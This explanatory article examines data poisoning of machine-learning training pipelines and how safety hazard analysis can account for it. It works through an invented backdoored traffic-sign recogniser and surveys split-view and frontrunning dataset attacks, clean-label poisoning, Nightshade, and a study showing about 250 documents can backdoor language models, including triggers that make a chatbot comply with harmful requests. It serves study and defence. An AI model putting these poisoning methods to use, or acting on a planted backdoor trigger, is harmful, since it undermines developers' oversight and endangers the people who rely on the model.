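# Data poisoning of machine-learning training pipelines and its treatment in hazard analysis

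## How a model is trained and what a hazard analysis does

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion, alteration or removal of training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. To train a model, a developer collects examples, labels each with the right answer, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. No programmer writes a rule for recognising a stop sign, as they would in ordinary software, and nobody can simply read the rule off the finished model. A person who can change the examples can therefore change the model's behaviour without changing the code.

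Engineers use hazard analysis to work out, before a system goes into service, how it could hurt someone and what would prevent that. Some of its techniques date from the 1950s, and it has traditionally dealt largely with parts that break and operators who make mistakes. Data poisoning fits awkwardly into this analysis because someone plants the flaw on purpose in the training data, perhaps long before the system is used, and the model may then work normally for years.

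### A sign recogniser and 100 bad images

In this invented example, whose numbers are illustrative, a carmaker builds a traffic-sign recogniser, which is software that takes a camera image and outputs the type of sign in it. The output goes to the vehicle's speed controller, which works the accelerator and the brakes. The controller stops the car if the output is "stop sign", but only adjusts the speed and lets the car drive on if the output is a speed limit.

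The carmaker trains the recogniser on 100,000 images from its own fleet, a public dataset and an outside labelling firm. Before release, the recogniser must pass an acceptance test of 10,000 images. In service, the fleet reads 5 million signs a day, so on average it reads 10,000 signs, as many as there are images in the test, in just under three minutes.

An attacker has poisoned 100 of the training images, or 0.1% of the set. As a result, the recogniser classifies stop signs with a certain mark as speed limit signs, but it classifies other stop signs correctly. This learned behaviour is called a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger.

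A training set of 100,000 images is realistic, though modest. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues released about that many street-level photographs from around the world, with labels for more than 300 classes of sign, in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019). *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 existing sign datasets. The smallest has 204 examples, and a Russian one has 105,509. The paper lists 206,388 for the Mapillary set, presumably counting signs rather than photographs. Its own dataset has more than 1.2 million samples, some of them artificially altered copies.

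### Eleven steps, and who handles the data

The training pipeline is the sequence of steps from requesting and collecting data to training, testing, deploying and retraining a model. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, divide it into eleven. The authors work mostly at Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, and they borrowed their method from factory engineering: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists, step by step, how a process can fail, with causes, effects, ratings and controls. For the invented carmaker the eleven steps look like this:

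| Step | What happens | Who supplies or touches the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team specifies which data it needs, from where and under what conditions | Perception engineers write the request; they have no images yet |
| 2. Collect data | Sensors, databases or users supply raw data | Drivers and cameras of the fleet; the people who photographed and compiled the public dataset |
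| 3. Ingest data | The data moves into the company's storage | Data engineers; outside parties that send or host files |
| 4. Validate data | Checks look for corrupt files, outliers, missing values and duplicates | Data engineers and their scripts |
| 5. Preprocess data | Engineers clean the data and convert it into the form that training needs | Annotators at the labelling firm; machine-learning engineers |
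| 6. Train model | An algorithm fits the model to the data | Machine-learning engineers |
| 7. Tune model | Engineers adjust settings and may train again | The same engineers |
| 8. Analyze model | Engineers measure errors and look for patterns in them | The same engineers, with data that they kept out of training |
| 9. Deploy model | Engineers build the model into the production system | Software integrators, who add no training data |
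| 10. Validate model | Testers check the model on data it has not met | Test engineers, who assemble the 10,000 acceptance images |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Results from the road come back and shape the next round | Cars, drivers and fleet analysts |

Deployment comes before validation in the example because deployment (step 9) means building the recogniser into the vehicle software. The acceptance test (step 10) takes place before any customer gets the recogniser.

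The original list has no step for labelling, so the labelling firm appears at step 5. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) has since added a step for constructing "ground truth", the field's term for the answers that training treats as correct. The addition matters here because labels are half of what the model learns from, and people outside the company often write them.

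*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 experts at six companies and four research institutes. The companies included a carmaker, direct suppliers to carmakers, and firms further down the supply chain, including a labelling specialist. Each tier has its own tools, standards and quality checks, and errors that enter early can pass through training and validation into the finished product. The study sorts the errors into 18 recurring types. One is the wrong class label, which the interviewees attributed to blurred category boundaries, tired annotators and poor checking. Another is limited review and logging, which makes it hard to trace who labelled what.

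That study examines unintentional errors. But a stop sign image labeled "speed limit" looks the same in the file whether a tired annotator or an attacker mislabeled it. Its format is valid and its label is permitted, so it passes the structural checks of step 4.

Some annotators do not work for labelling firms. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), another interview study, describes a growing "annotation industry" alongside crowd-sourcing, and lists unclear data collection processes among the industry's problems. In *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024), professional annotators answered questions about signs in a random subset of 3,957 Mapillary images, while the researchers used "gaming crowds" for a second dataset. The researchers also searched the Mapillary images for signs that the original annotators had missed, and added boxes around any they found.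 A public dataset can therefore be edited several times by people who have never met.

More people handle the data when a dataset is compiled from several sources. Zhao and colleagues drew their images from academic datasets, dataset-sharing platforms, government portals and other public internet sources, then harmonised the labels with manual review at the category level. A carmaker that downloads such a collection relies on all of those sources. This is why OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a non-profit body for software security, counts data as a new element of the supply chain and calls for extra protection of the development environment as well as the live system.

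After step 11 the process begins again. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe a model's life as a spiral, in which data from operation is used to train its successor. Schmitt and colleagues recommend regular retraining but advise against on-line learning, in which a model keeps changing while in service, because untested behaviour could then reach the road. Offline retraining avoids that problem but does not remove old data, so the 100 images will also be used to train the next version of the recogniser unless someone finds and removes them.

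### What counts as the hazard

Safety engineers start with the injury and work backwards to its causes. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives the clearest definitions. It is the manual for system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards that arise from inadequate control as well as component failure.

A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders want to prevent, such as injury, property damage or mission failure. A *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. The distinction is useful because engineers control the system but have only partial control, or none, over its environment. In the handbook's example of a nuclear power plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the closest town. The engineers cannot control the wind, but they can prevent the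 release, so the release is the hazard.

A *safety constraint* is a requirement that, if met, prevents a hazard, and the usual way to write one is to turn the hazard around. For the car:

- Loss L-1: people suffer injury in a collision.
- Hazard H-1: the vehicle enters a junction without stopping where it must stop (leads to L-1).
- Safety constraint SC-1: the vehicle must stop before it enters any junction where it must stop (prevents H-1).

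Cameras, signs and training data do not appear in any of these lines, but poisoned training data can still lead to H-1. In one car, for example, the 100 images have left a backdoor in the recogniser. For months the car halts at every stop sign it meets. Then someone puts the mark on a sign. As the car approaches, the recogniser reports a speed limit, so the controller keeps driving and the car enters the junction. H-1 exists only from that moment. L-1 may follow if a lorry is coming, but nobody is hurt if the crossing road is empty.

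The poisoning is therefore a *cause* of the hazard. The *STPA Handbook* requires a hazard to describe the system as a whole, not a fault in one of its components, and lists "brake failure" and "hydraulic leak" as typical mistakes. A poisoned recogniser is also a component fault. Without this condition, having a backdoor in a car's recogniser would seem to qualify as a hazard under the bare definition, because it is a state of the car that leads to injury in a bad enough environment, such as one with a marked sign and a lorry.

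The rule matters in practice because a hazard that names one cause makes the others easy to overlook. If the carmaker had recorded "the training data contains poisoned images" as its hazard, a team could audit the dataset, remove the 100 images and close the entry. The car could still run through a junction because snow covered the sign, an annotator made an honest mistake, or the brakes failed.

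*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) gives a machine-learning system that "produces faulty information" as an example of a hazard. On that reading, the misread sign would already be the hazard. However, the paper's main example is an application that recommends hiking trails, which delivers only information. Whether the misreading counts as a hazard depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary, and Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. The carmaker designs the controller and the brakes as well as the recogniser, so its boundary includes the whole vehicle. A supplier that sells only the recogniser might reasonably draw a tighter one. With either boundary, the poisoning is a cause of the hazard.

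The causes can be failure modes or threats. A *failure mode* is a way a component or process step can fail to do its job. The recogniser has the failure mode "reports a speed limit for a stop sign", and step 4 of the pipeline has the failure mode "lets a wrongly labelled image through". A *threat* is a possible harmful act by someone who intends it. The attacker's tampering with the 100 images is a threat. The backdoor it leaves is a flaw in the product, and engineers can look for it without identifying the attacker. Intention also changes how analysts estimate likelihood. Brakes wear out at a rate engineers can measure, but attacks have no such rate, so security standards have analysts rate how easily someone could carry out the attack.

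During the months before it is triggered, the backdoor can be called a *latent hazard*, meaning a flaw already in the system that no routine check reveals and that becomes a hazard once a triggering condition occurs. This is looser than the handbook's usage, in which the flaw is still only a cause, but it conveys how hard such a flaw is to find. Qi and colleagues point out that the root cause of a machine-learning failure can lie in data collection or training, and that engineers who only observe failures in operation cannot fully trace it.

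Engineers keep all this in a *hazard log*, which they maintain as a record of each hazard's causes, rating, mitigations, evidence, owner and status, and of the residual risk that remains once the mitigations are in place. They should start the log before collecting any images. Schmitt and colleagues' 2026 extension of the pipeline adds a "Step Zero" for problem definition and system-level hazard analysis before the first data request. At that stage the carmaker can already enter H-1, its link to L-1, and SC-1. It can also list poisoned training data as one of several causes, along with snow and worn brakes, even though nobody has tampered with anything yet. The rating, mitigations and evidence are still blank.

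## What counts as data poisoning

The carmaker needs a definition that distinguishes attacks from honest mistakes if it is to list poisoned training data as a separate cause in its hazard log. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the current attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The taxonomy excludes flaws that arise without an adversary.

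An attacker could also remove data. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that almost all the literature on poisoning the text-trained models behind chatbots deals with inserting or substituting data, and they call deletion understudied. If a labelling firm quietly drops every photo of a snow-covered stop sign, it changes what the recogniser learns, much as mislabelling those photos would, so it makes sense to count removal as poisoning too.

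### The attacker's goal, access and knowledge

The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the type of system and its life-cycle stage, and then by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. An attacker may want to break *availability*, making the system useless to everyone, violate *integrity*, making it give the outputs the attacker prefers, or compromise *privacy*, making it leak information. So far, poisoning has rarely been used against privacy. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 papers in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* and knew of no poisoning attack on privacy, although Vassilev and colleagues now cite work in which poisoning helps an attacker infer general properties of the training data.

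An attack counts as data poisoning when the attacker controls some of the training data. Some attackers may also control the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, while others may only be able to send it queries. An attacker may know everything about the system (a "white-box" attack), almost nothing ("black-box") or something in between ("gray-box").

Suppose the carmaker's attacker works at the labelling firm. The attacker wants cars to run certain stop signs while everything else works, which is an integrity violation. They can change images and labels before training, and can later put the mark on a real sign. They know which classes of sign the recogniser must tell apart, but not how the network is built, so this is a gray-box attack. More knowledge would help them design better poison, but the act counts as poisoning regardless of how much they know.

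### The attacker's problem and the trainer's problem

Cinà and colleagues write poisoning as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. In a slightly more general form than theirs:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; A(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta},\, \theta)$$

The part after "where" is ordinary training:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
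- $D$ is the clean training data and $D_p^{\delta}$ is the poison. The sign $\cup$ means that the trainer pools the two, without knowing which is which.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the *training loss*, a single number for how badly the model's outputs fit the labels in the pooled data. It is unrelated to a loss in hazard analysis, such as the injury L-1.
- $\arg\min$ picks out the parameters that make the training loss as small as possible, and $\theta^*$ is the result, the finished model. The sign $\in$ ("belongs to") allows for several sets of parameters that do equally well.

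The rest belongs to the attacker:

- $\delta$ is the set of changes that the attacker makes to the poison samples, such as altered pixels, an added mark or a new label.
- $\Delta$ contains all the changes open to them. An attacker who has to get past an annotator may be limited to changes too faint to see.
- $A$ scores the finished model by the attacker's own standard, and $\max$ means that they look for the $\delta$ with the highest score.

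The trainer sets $\theta$ by training the model as intended, so the attacker has to predict what $\theta$ will result. Each heading of the taxonomy therefore has a place in the formula. The goal is $A$, the access is $\Delta$, and the accuracy of the prediction depends on the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who cannot see the data or the model can train a substitute model on similar data and hope that poison designed for it also works on the real one. According to Cinà and colleagues, most black-box poisoning works this way.

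Finding the best poison takes a lot of computation, since each candidate $\delta$ in principle requires another round of training. The most direct methods require too much computation for large neural networks, so researchers use approximations. The attacker targeting the carmaker can skip the optimisation by adding a fixed mark to some images and changing their labels. According to the survey, such poison may be less effective and easier to detect.

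### Ten points that move a threshold

A very small classifier illustrates both problems. It sorts numbers into a low class and a high class, and learns from 100 low points with a mean of 2 and 100 high points with a mean of 8. It sets its threshold midway between the means, at 5. Assume that every number above 5 belongs to the high class, so the clean classifier makes no mistakes.

The parameters here are the two class means. Computing each one is a simple case of minimising a training loss, because the mean is the value with the smallest total squared distance to the points in its class.

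Now the attacker adds ten points at 20 and labels them low:

- New low mean: (100 × 2 + 10 × 20) / 110 = 400 / 110 ≈ 3.64
- New threshold: (3.64 + 8) / 2 ≈ 5.82

The classifier now misclassifies every input between 5 and about 5.82 as low. An input of 5.5 changes class, while the results for 4 and 7 stay the same. If no real input falls in that band, the attack has changed the model without harming anyone. The poison works even though the finished model still classifies 20 as high, contrary to the poison's label.

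More generally, *k* points at position *a*, all labelled low, put the threshold at 5 + *k*(*a* − 2) / (2(100 + *k*)). The threshold rises with *a*, so an attacker who wants the widest band of errors should make *a* as large as possible. If the data format accepts nothing above 20, then $\Delta$ ends at 20, and ten points labelled low produce the widest band when all of them are at 20.

An attacker can also move the threshold by deleting data. Suppose half of the low points average 1 and the other half average 3. Deleting the half that averages 1 raises the low mean to 3 and the threshold to 5.5, although every remaining point is genuine and correctly labeled.

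This classifier is too simple for a precise attack, because an attacker can't make it misclassify 5.5 without also making it misclassify everything between 5 and 5.5. A neural network has far more parameters, so an attacker can change its outputs for a few inputs while leaving the rest nearly unchanged.

### Which inputs the model gets wrong

| Kind of poisoning | Inputs the model misreads | What the attacker does after training | In the sign recogniser |
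|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Many or all ordinary inputs | Nothing | It confuses stop signs and speed limits everywhere |
| Targeted | A few chosen inputs, or a chosen group | Nothing | It misreads the stop sign at one particular junction |
| Backdoor | Any input with the trigger | Adds the trigger to an input | It misreads stop signs that bear the mark |

Availability poisoning is the oldest of these. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which researchers filled spam emails with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on those emails learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages. In the formula, $A$ is the model's error on clean data. The damage usually appears in standard accuracy figures, so a carmaker that does any testing has a good chance of noticing it.

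In a targeted or backdoor attack, $A$ rewards both high *clean accuracy* and a high *attack success rate*. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs that contain no trigger, and the attacker wants it high so that nobody becomes suspicious. Attack success rate is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. Because clean accuracy can stay high, a recogniser with a backdoor can pass its acceptance test.

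The first backdoor attack, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. Similarly, the carmaker's 100 images show stop signs with the mark, labeled "speed limit". Vassilev and colleagues say that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs in use. For the car, someone has to put the mark on a sign, though not necessarily the attacker. If the trigger is simple enough, graffiti or a shop sticker might resemble it closely enough to activate the backdoor.

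Targeted poisoning is also harder to distinguish from backdoor poisoning when the target is a *subpopulation*, a group of inputs that share some features. Researchers have poisoned models in this way. If someone poisoned the recogniser against stop signs in fog, NIST would classify the attack as targeted poisoning, because nobody adds a trigger. For a safety engineer, the flaw is a latent hazard just like the backdoor, because fog activates it as the mark activates the backdoor.

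### Poison with the right label

A careful second annotator would probably catch the carmaker's 100 images, because the labels are plainly wrong. *Clean-label* poison passes that check because the attacker changes only the sample, and every sample carries the label a person would give it.

Sometimes attackers can't choose the labels on their poisoned data, because someone else does the labelling. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-sharing platform, but antivirus software labels it.

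One clean-label method is *feature collision*. It relies on the part of a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, from which a final layer picks the class. Against the sign recogniser it would go like this:

1. The attacker picks the stop sign that the model should misread, and obtains a photo of it, *z*.
2. They take an ordinary photo of a speed limit sign, *x*.
3. They search for a faint change to *x* that makes its features as close as possible to those of *z*. In symbols, they minimise $\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(z)\|^2$, where $\phi$ is the feature extractor and the bars measure distance.
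4. An annotator sees a speed limit sign and correctly labels it as one.
5. The final layer learns that features like these mean "speed limit", and the model then gives that answer for *z*.

Step 5 depends on the feature extractor staying the same. It roughly does when a company downloads a trained network and retrains only the last layer, but not when the company trains the whole network from scratch. Cinà and colleagues report that the method also works less well when the attacker does not know the exact extractor. Researchers have since found other clean-label methods that work when the network is trained from scratch.

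Poisoning with correctly labelled points is usually less effective than poisoning with false labels. In the threshold example, ten genuine low points at 4.9 raise the threshold only to about 5.13, while ten false labels raised it to 5.82. Reaching 5.82 with genuine low points takes about 130 of them.

### Problems that resemble poisoning

| Problem | Example | Why it is not data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
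| Label noise | Annotators mislabel some stop signs by accident | Nobody intends to change the model |
| Sampling bias | Most training photos come from sunny regions, and the recogniser does badly in snow | The selection is lopsided, but nobody made it so in order to change the model |
| Drift | A country redesigns its signs after training | The world has changed and the training data have not |
| Altered inputs at run time, or *evasion* | Someone designs a sticker that fools a cleanly trained recogniser | The attack leaves the training data and the model alone |
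| Prompt injection | A chatbot summarises a vehicle report and obeys an instruction hidden in it | The attack works through text that the model reads in use |
| Tampering with weights | An intruder edits the parameters in the finished model file | The attack bypasses the training data |

Label noise and sampling bias differ from poisoning only in intent, which may leave no trace in the data. More generally, Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The carmaker therefore needs evidence from outside the 100 images, such as who uploaded them and when, to record them as an attack.

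Companies retrain their models to keep up with drift, which can give an attacker a chance to poison them. NIST's taxonomy mentions attack detectors for industrial control systems, which operators often retrain for this reason. An attacker can feed such a detector false signals during retraining so that it later fails to detect the real attack.

Evasion and backdoor attacks can be hard to tell apart on the road, since both may use a sticker on a stop sign. An evasion sticker exploits a weakness the model learned from unpoisoned data, whereas a backdoor sticker triggers a response that someone trained into the model by poisoning its data. The carmaker could check for a backdoor by testing the sticker on a version of the model trained without the suspect data, where a backdoor sticker should have little effect.

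Writers also disagree about how broadly to use the word "poisoning". NIST classes tampering with weights as *model poisoning*, separate from data poisoning, and Fendley and colleagues complain that researchers use "poisoning" alone for both. Prompt injection is a different problem, which arises because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* uses a wider definition that covers data a model "learns from or retrieves", including documents a chatbot looks up while answering. That may suit a security team, which has to protect both training data and retrieved documents. The narrower meaning is more useful to the carmaker because the remedies differ. Deleting a false document fixes a chatbot that looks things up, but deleting a poisoned image does not fix a recogniser that has already learned from it.

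### Nightshade, Poison Fountain and the Pravda network

In the carmaker's case, someone meant to change the model, had access to its training data, and succeeded. Intent, access and effect do not always occur together when people publish material on the open web and AI companies collect it.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that artists can run on their pictures before posting them. A treated picture looks unchanged to a person, but to an image generator its features resemble those of something else. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures and their captions learns the wrong association. An attack with only 50 optimised samples had a high probability of making SDXL, then the newest version of the Stable Diffusion generator, draw a cow whenever a user asked for a car. The damage spreads to related words, so poison aimed at "fantasy art" also affects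 "dragon". After 250 separate attacks on different words, SDXL could no longer produce meaningful images of anything, which means the targeted attacks had together become an availability attack.

On balance, Nightshade is data poisoning, whether or not artists are justified in using it. Shan and colleagues call it a poisoning attack, and they also offer it as copyright protection against companies that ignore requests not to collect an artist's work. Artists downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. An artist could fairly object to the word "attack", since they altered their own picture on their own website and the company put it into a training set. But the NIST definition requires only control of part of the training data, with no break-in, and Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add samples and has no access to the rest of the pipeline. Artists who use Nightshade also intend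 to corrupt the model, as a way to protect their copyright.

A definition based on effect would also require that the altered data change the model. Shan and colleagues point out that if a company detects treated pictures and discards them, the artist still gets what they wanted, because the model does not train on their work. By this definition, nothing has been poisoned. Treated pictures can also reach models the artist never had in mind. A treated photo of a stop sign might end up in a public dataset and then in the training data for the carmaker's recogniser. It might well do nothing there, since the researchers found that their alterations had little effect on models that match images with text, whose feature extractors learn a different task.

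Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, is a project whose intent is documented but whose effect is not yet known. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) explains that the project asks website owners to link to pages of incorrect or harmful information. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, are supposed to pick up these pages. Futurism, a technology news site, says the project aims to sabotage AI models. The claim that its members work for major US AI companies comes from one anonymous person who spoke to *The Register*, so it deserves some caution. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes *The Register* as saying that the project was inspired by an Anthropic paper on how few malicious documents an attack needs.

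Poison Fountain is poisoning from the first link if judged by intent, but only once a model gets worse if judged by effect. Pages that a crawler skips or a filter discards never reach training, so they can't have that effect. "Attempted poisoning" is probably the fairest description until someone shows that the pages reached a training set. A hazard analysis can include both views, because the threat exists as soon as people try to poison the data, while the flaw exists only if the data get in and the model learns from them.

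The Pravda network is harder to classify because nobody outside it can be sure of its purpose. It is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages. Some researchers suspect that the sites are written more for crawlers than for people, in the hope that language models will absorb their claims. If they are right, the network is an example of poisoning with an integrity goal, and publishing on the open web gives it the same kind of access as a Nightshade user. But propaganda for human readers would look much the same and would reach training sets by the same route. If that is what the sites are, a model that learned falsehoods from them would have a problem of biased data rather than poisoning. Someone who cares only about the effect would treat the two cases alike, and a company cleaning its training data has good reason to do so.

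A chatbot repeating the Pravda network's claims also does not prove that the network poisoned the model. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* relays a writer's account of spending 20 minutes on a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. Despite the paper's title, the chatbots more likely looked up the page while answering, because that is very fast for training. To show that the Pravda network has poisoned a model, someone would have to get the model to produce the claims with web search switched off, trace them to the network's pages, and find evidence that the publishers meant models to learn them.

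## How poisoned data enters a training set and how much is needed

For years, most researchers assumed that an attacker could already change the training data, and studied what the attacker could do with it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could get data into a real training set. They found two ways, which depend on how maintainers distribute their datasets.

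### Links that change and snapshots that don't

The largest image datasets are too big to distribute as files. LAION-5B pairs five billion images with captions, and the images take up several hundred terabytes. Its maintainers instead publish a list of links and captions, and each developer downloads the images from the websites that host them. Those images can change after the list is published. If a website's owner lets its domain name lapse, whoever buys the name can put any image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning* because the developer gets a different image from the one the curator saw. It works because developers trust that the images haven't changed.

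At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset in the study. For $1,000, the paper's table gives shares from 0.01% to 0.61%, while its text gives 0.02% to 0.79%. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of collection, an attacker could already buy the domains behind 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

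People were still downloading these datasets. The researchers bought six lapsed domains from each one, served no images, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, in a private copy of LAION-400M. They left the captions alone, since a domain buyer can't change those. The attack made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A second version, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable, worked more than 90% of the time.

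Their other attack, *frontrunning*, targets text datasets, many of which draw on Wikipedia. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and offers periodic snapshots instead. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever is on the page when it is captured, and developers have no guarantee that moderators will have finished their work by then. The capture times were predictable, and the researchers estimated that an attacker could have used them to get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that editing limits and address bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

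After the researchers disclosed the problem, the maintainers of six datasets (two from the Conceptual Captions family and four from LAION) began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if the file changes. The researchers also added a hash check to the download tool that accounted for about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

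Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one Conceptual Captions set, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Website owners routinely resize and recompress pictures, so a developer who requires a match loses most of the dataset.

If the carmaker's public sign dataset comes as files, split-view poisoning can't happen when the carmaker obtains the dataset. It could still have happened earlier, if whoever compiled the files downloaded them from a list of links. Anyone can also publish a poisoned dataset. Fendley and colleagues note that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, hosts over 100,000 public datasets, and they regard unrestricted access as a significant security risk. A developer who picks a popular dataset may assume that somebody else has vetted it.

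### Suppliers, insiders and users

Unlike a domain buyer, an attacker at the carmaker's labelling firm can change the labels as well as the images. How easily an attacker could get such a job is an open question. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that language-model developers often buy training examples from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied this route less than the public web.

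The carmaker trusts the firm's staff to label what they see, and probably relies on spot checks to catch those who don't. Suppose it relabels a random 1,000 of its 100,000 images. On average the sample contains one of the attacker's 100 images, but there is a 37% chance that it contains none (0.99^100). Even if one turns up, a measured error rate of 0.1% gives little reason to suspect an attack.

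Insiders at the carmaker have even more freedom. Its data engineers can alter files between storage and training, and the carmaker assumes that anyone with permission to change the data has a good reason. Carlini and colleagues' defences similarly assume that everyone who maintains, curates or downloads the dataset is honest, and that nobody has tampered with the list itself. Hashes don't protect against an insider who alters an image before computing its hash, because the altered image will match.

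User feedback enters at the end of the pipeline. If the carmaker let drivers correct misread signs on the dashboard screen and retrained on their corrections, it would be trusting that dishonest drivers were few and uncoordinated. Chatbot developers take a similar risk when they train models on people's ratings of answers. In earlier work cited by Souly and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr studied how an attacker could plant a backdoor by poisoning such ratings.

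Developers also *fine-tune* models, training them further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. The carmaker might download a general vision model and fine-tune it on signs. Developers tend to trust such a dataset more than the open web because it is often private and small enough to inspect. But an attacker needs few poisoned examples to corrupt a small dataset. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to give arbitrary words a negative slant in a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

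### 250 documents

Before 2025, studies of poisoned language models usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed share, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more text and 0.1% of it soon becomes more than any attacker could plausibly plant. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the attacker needs a fixed share or only a fixed number of documents.

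The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of available computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination with three random seeds, 72 models in total.

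The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The share that this makes up depends on the dataset:

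| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007%, or 1 token in about 14,000 |
| 600 million parameters, usual data | 12 billion | 0.0035%, or 1 in about 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters, usual data | 260 billion | 0.00016%, or 1 in about 620,000 |

The 13-billion-parameter model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents. If the amount needed depended on the poisoned share of the training data, this model would have needed as large a share as the 600-million-parameter model trained on its usual data. That share would be 9.1 million tokens, or about 5,400 documents.

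The researchers then tried a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training an existing open model, Pythia-6.9B, from a halfway point. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on.

In a related test, however, the attack took about 4,100 poisoned samples, not 250. The switch became reliable after four batches of 1,024 samples, all of them poisoned. An attacker who scattered the poison might need fewer, because poison packed this tightly works less efficiently. "Near-constant" in the paper's title means constant as the dataset grows, and different backdoors can still need very different amounts.

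The fine-tuning results were similar. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

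For these GPT-3.5-turbo runs, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula in which *n* is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

More clean data lowers the success rate by making 2/*n* smaller, but more poison has a much stronger effect, making the exponent smaller and bringing the success rate closer to 1. By the formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the 17% is a rough guide.

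Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The order of the data also mattered. In the Llama experiments, poison concentrated at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed weakened it.

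### Whether more clean data dilutes the poison

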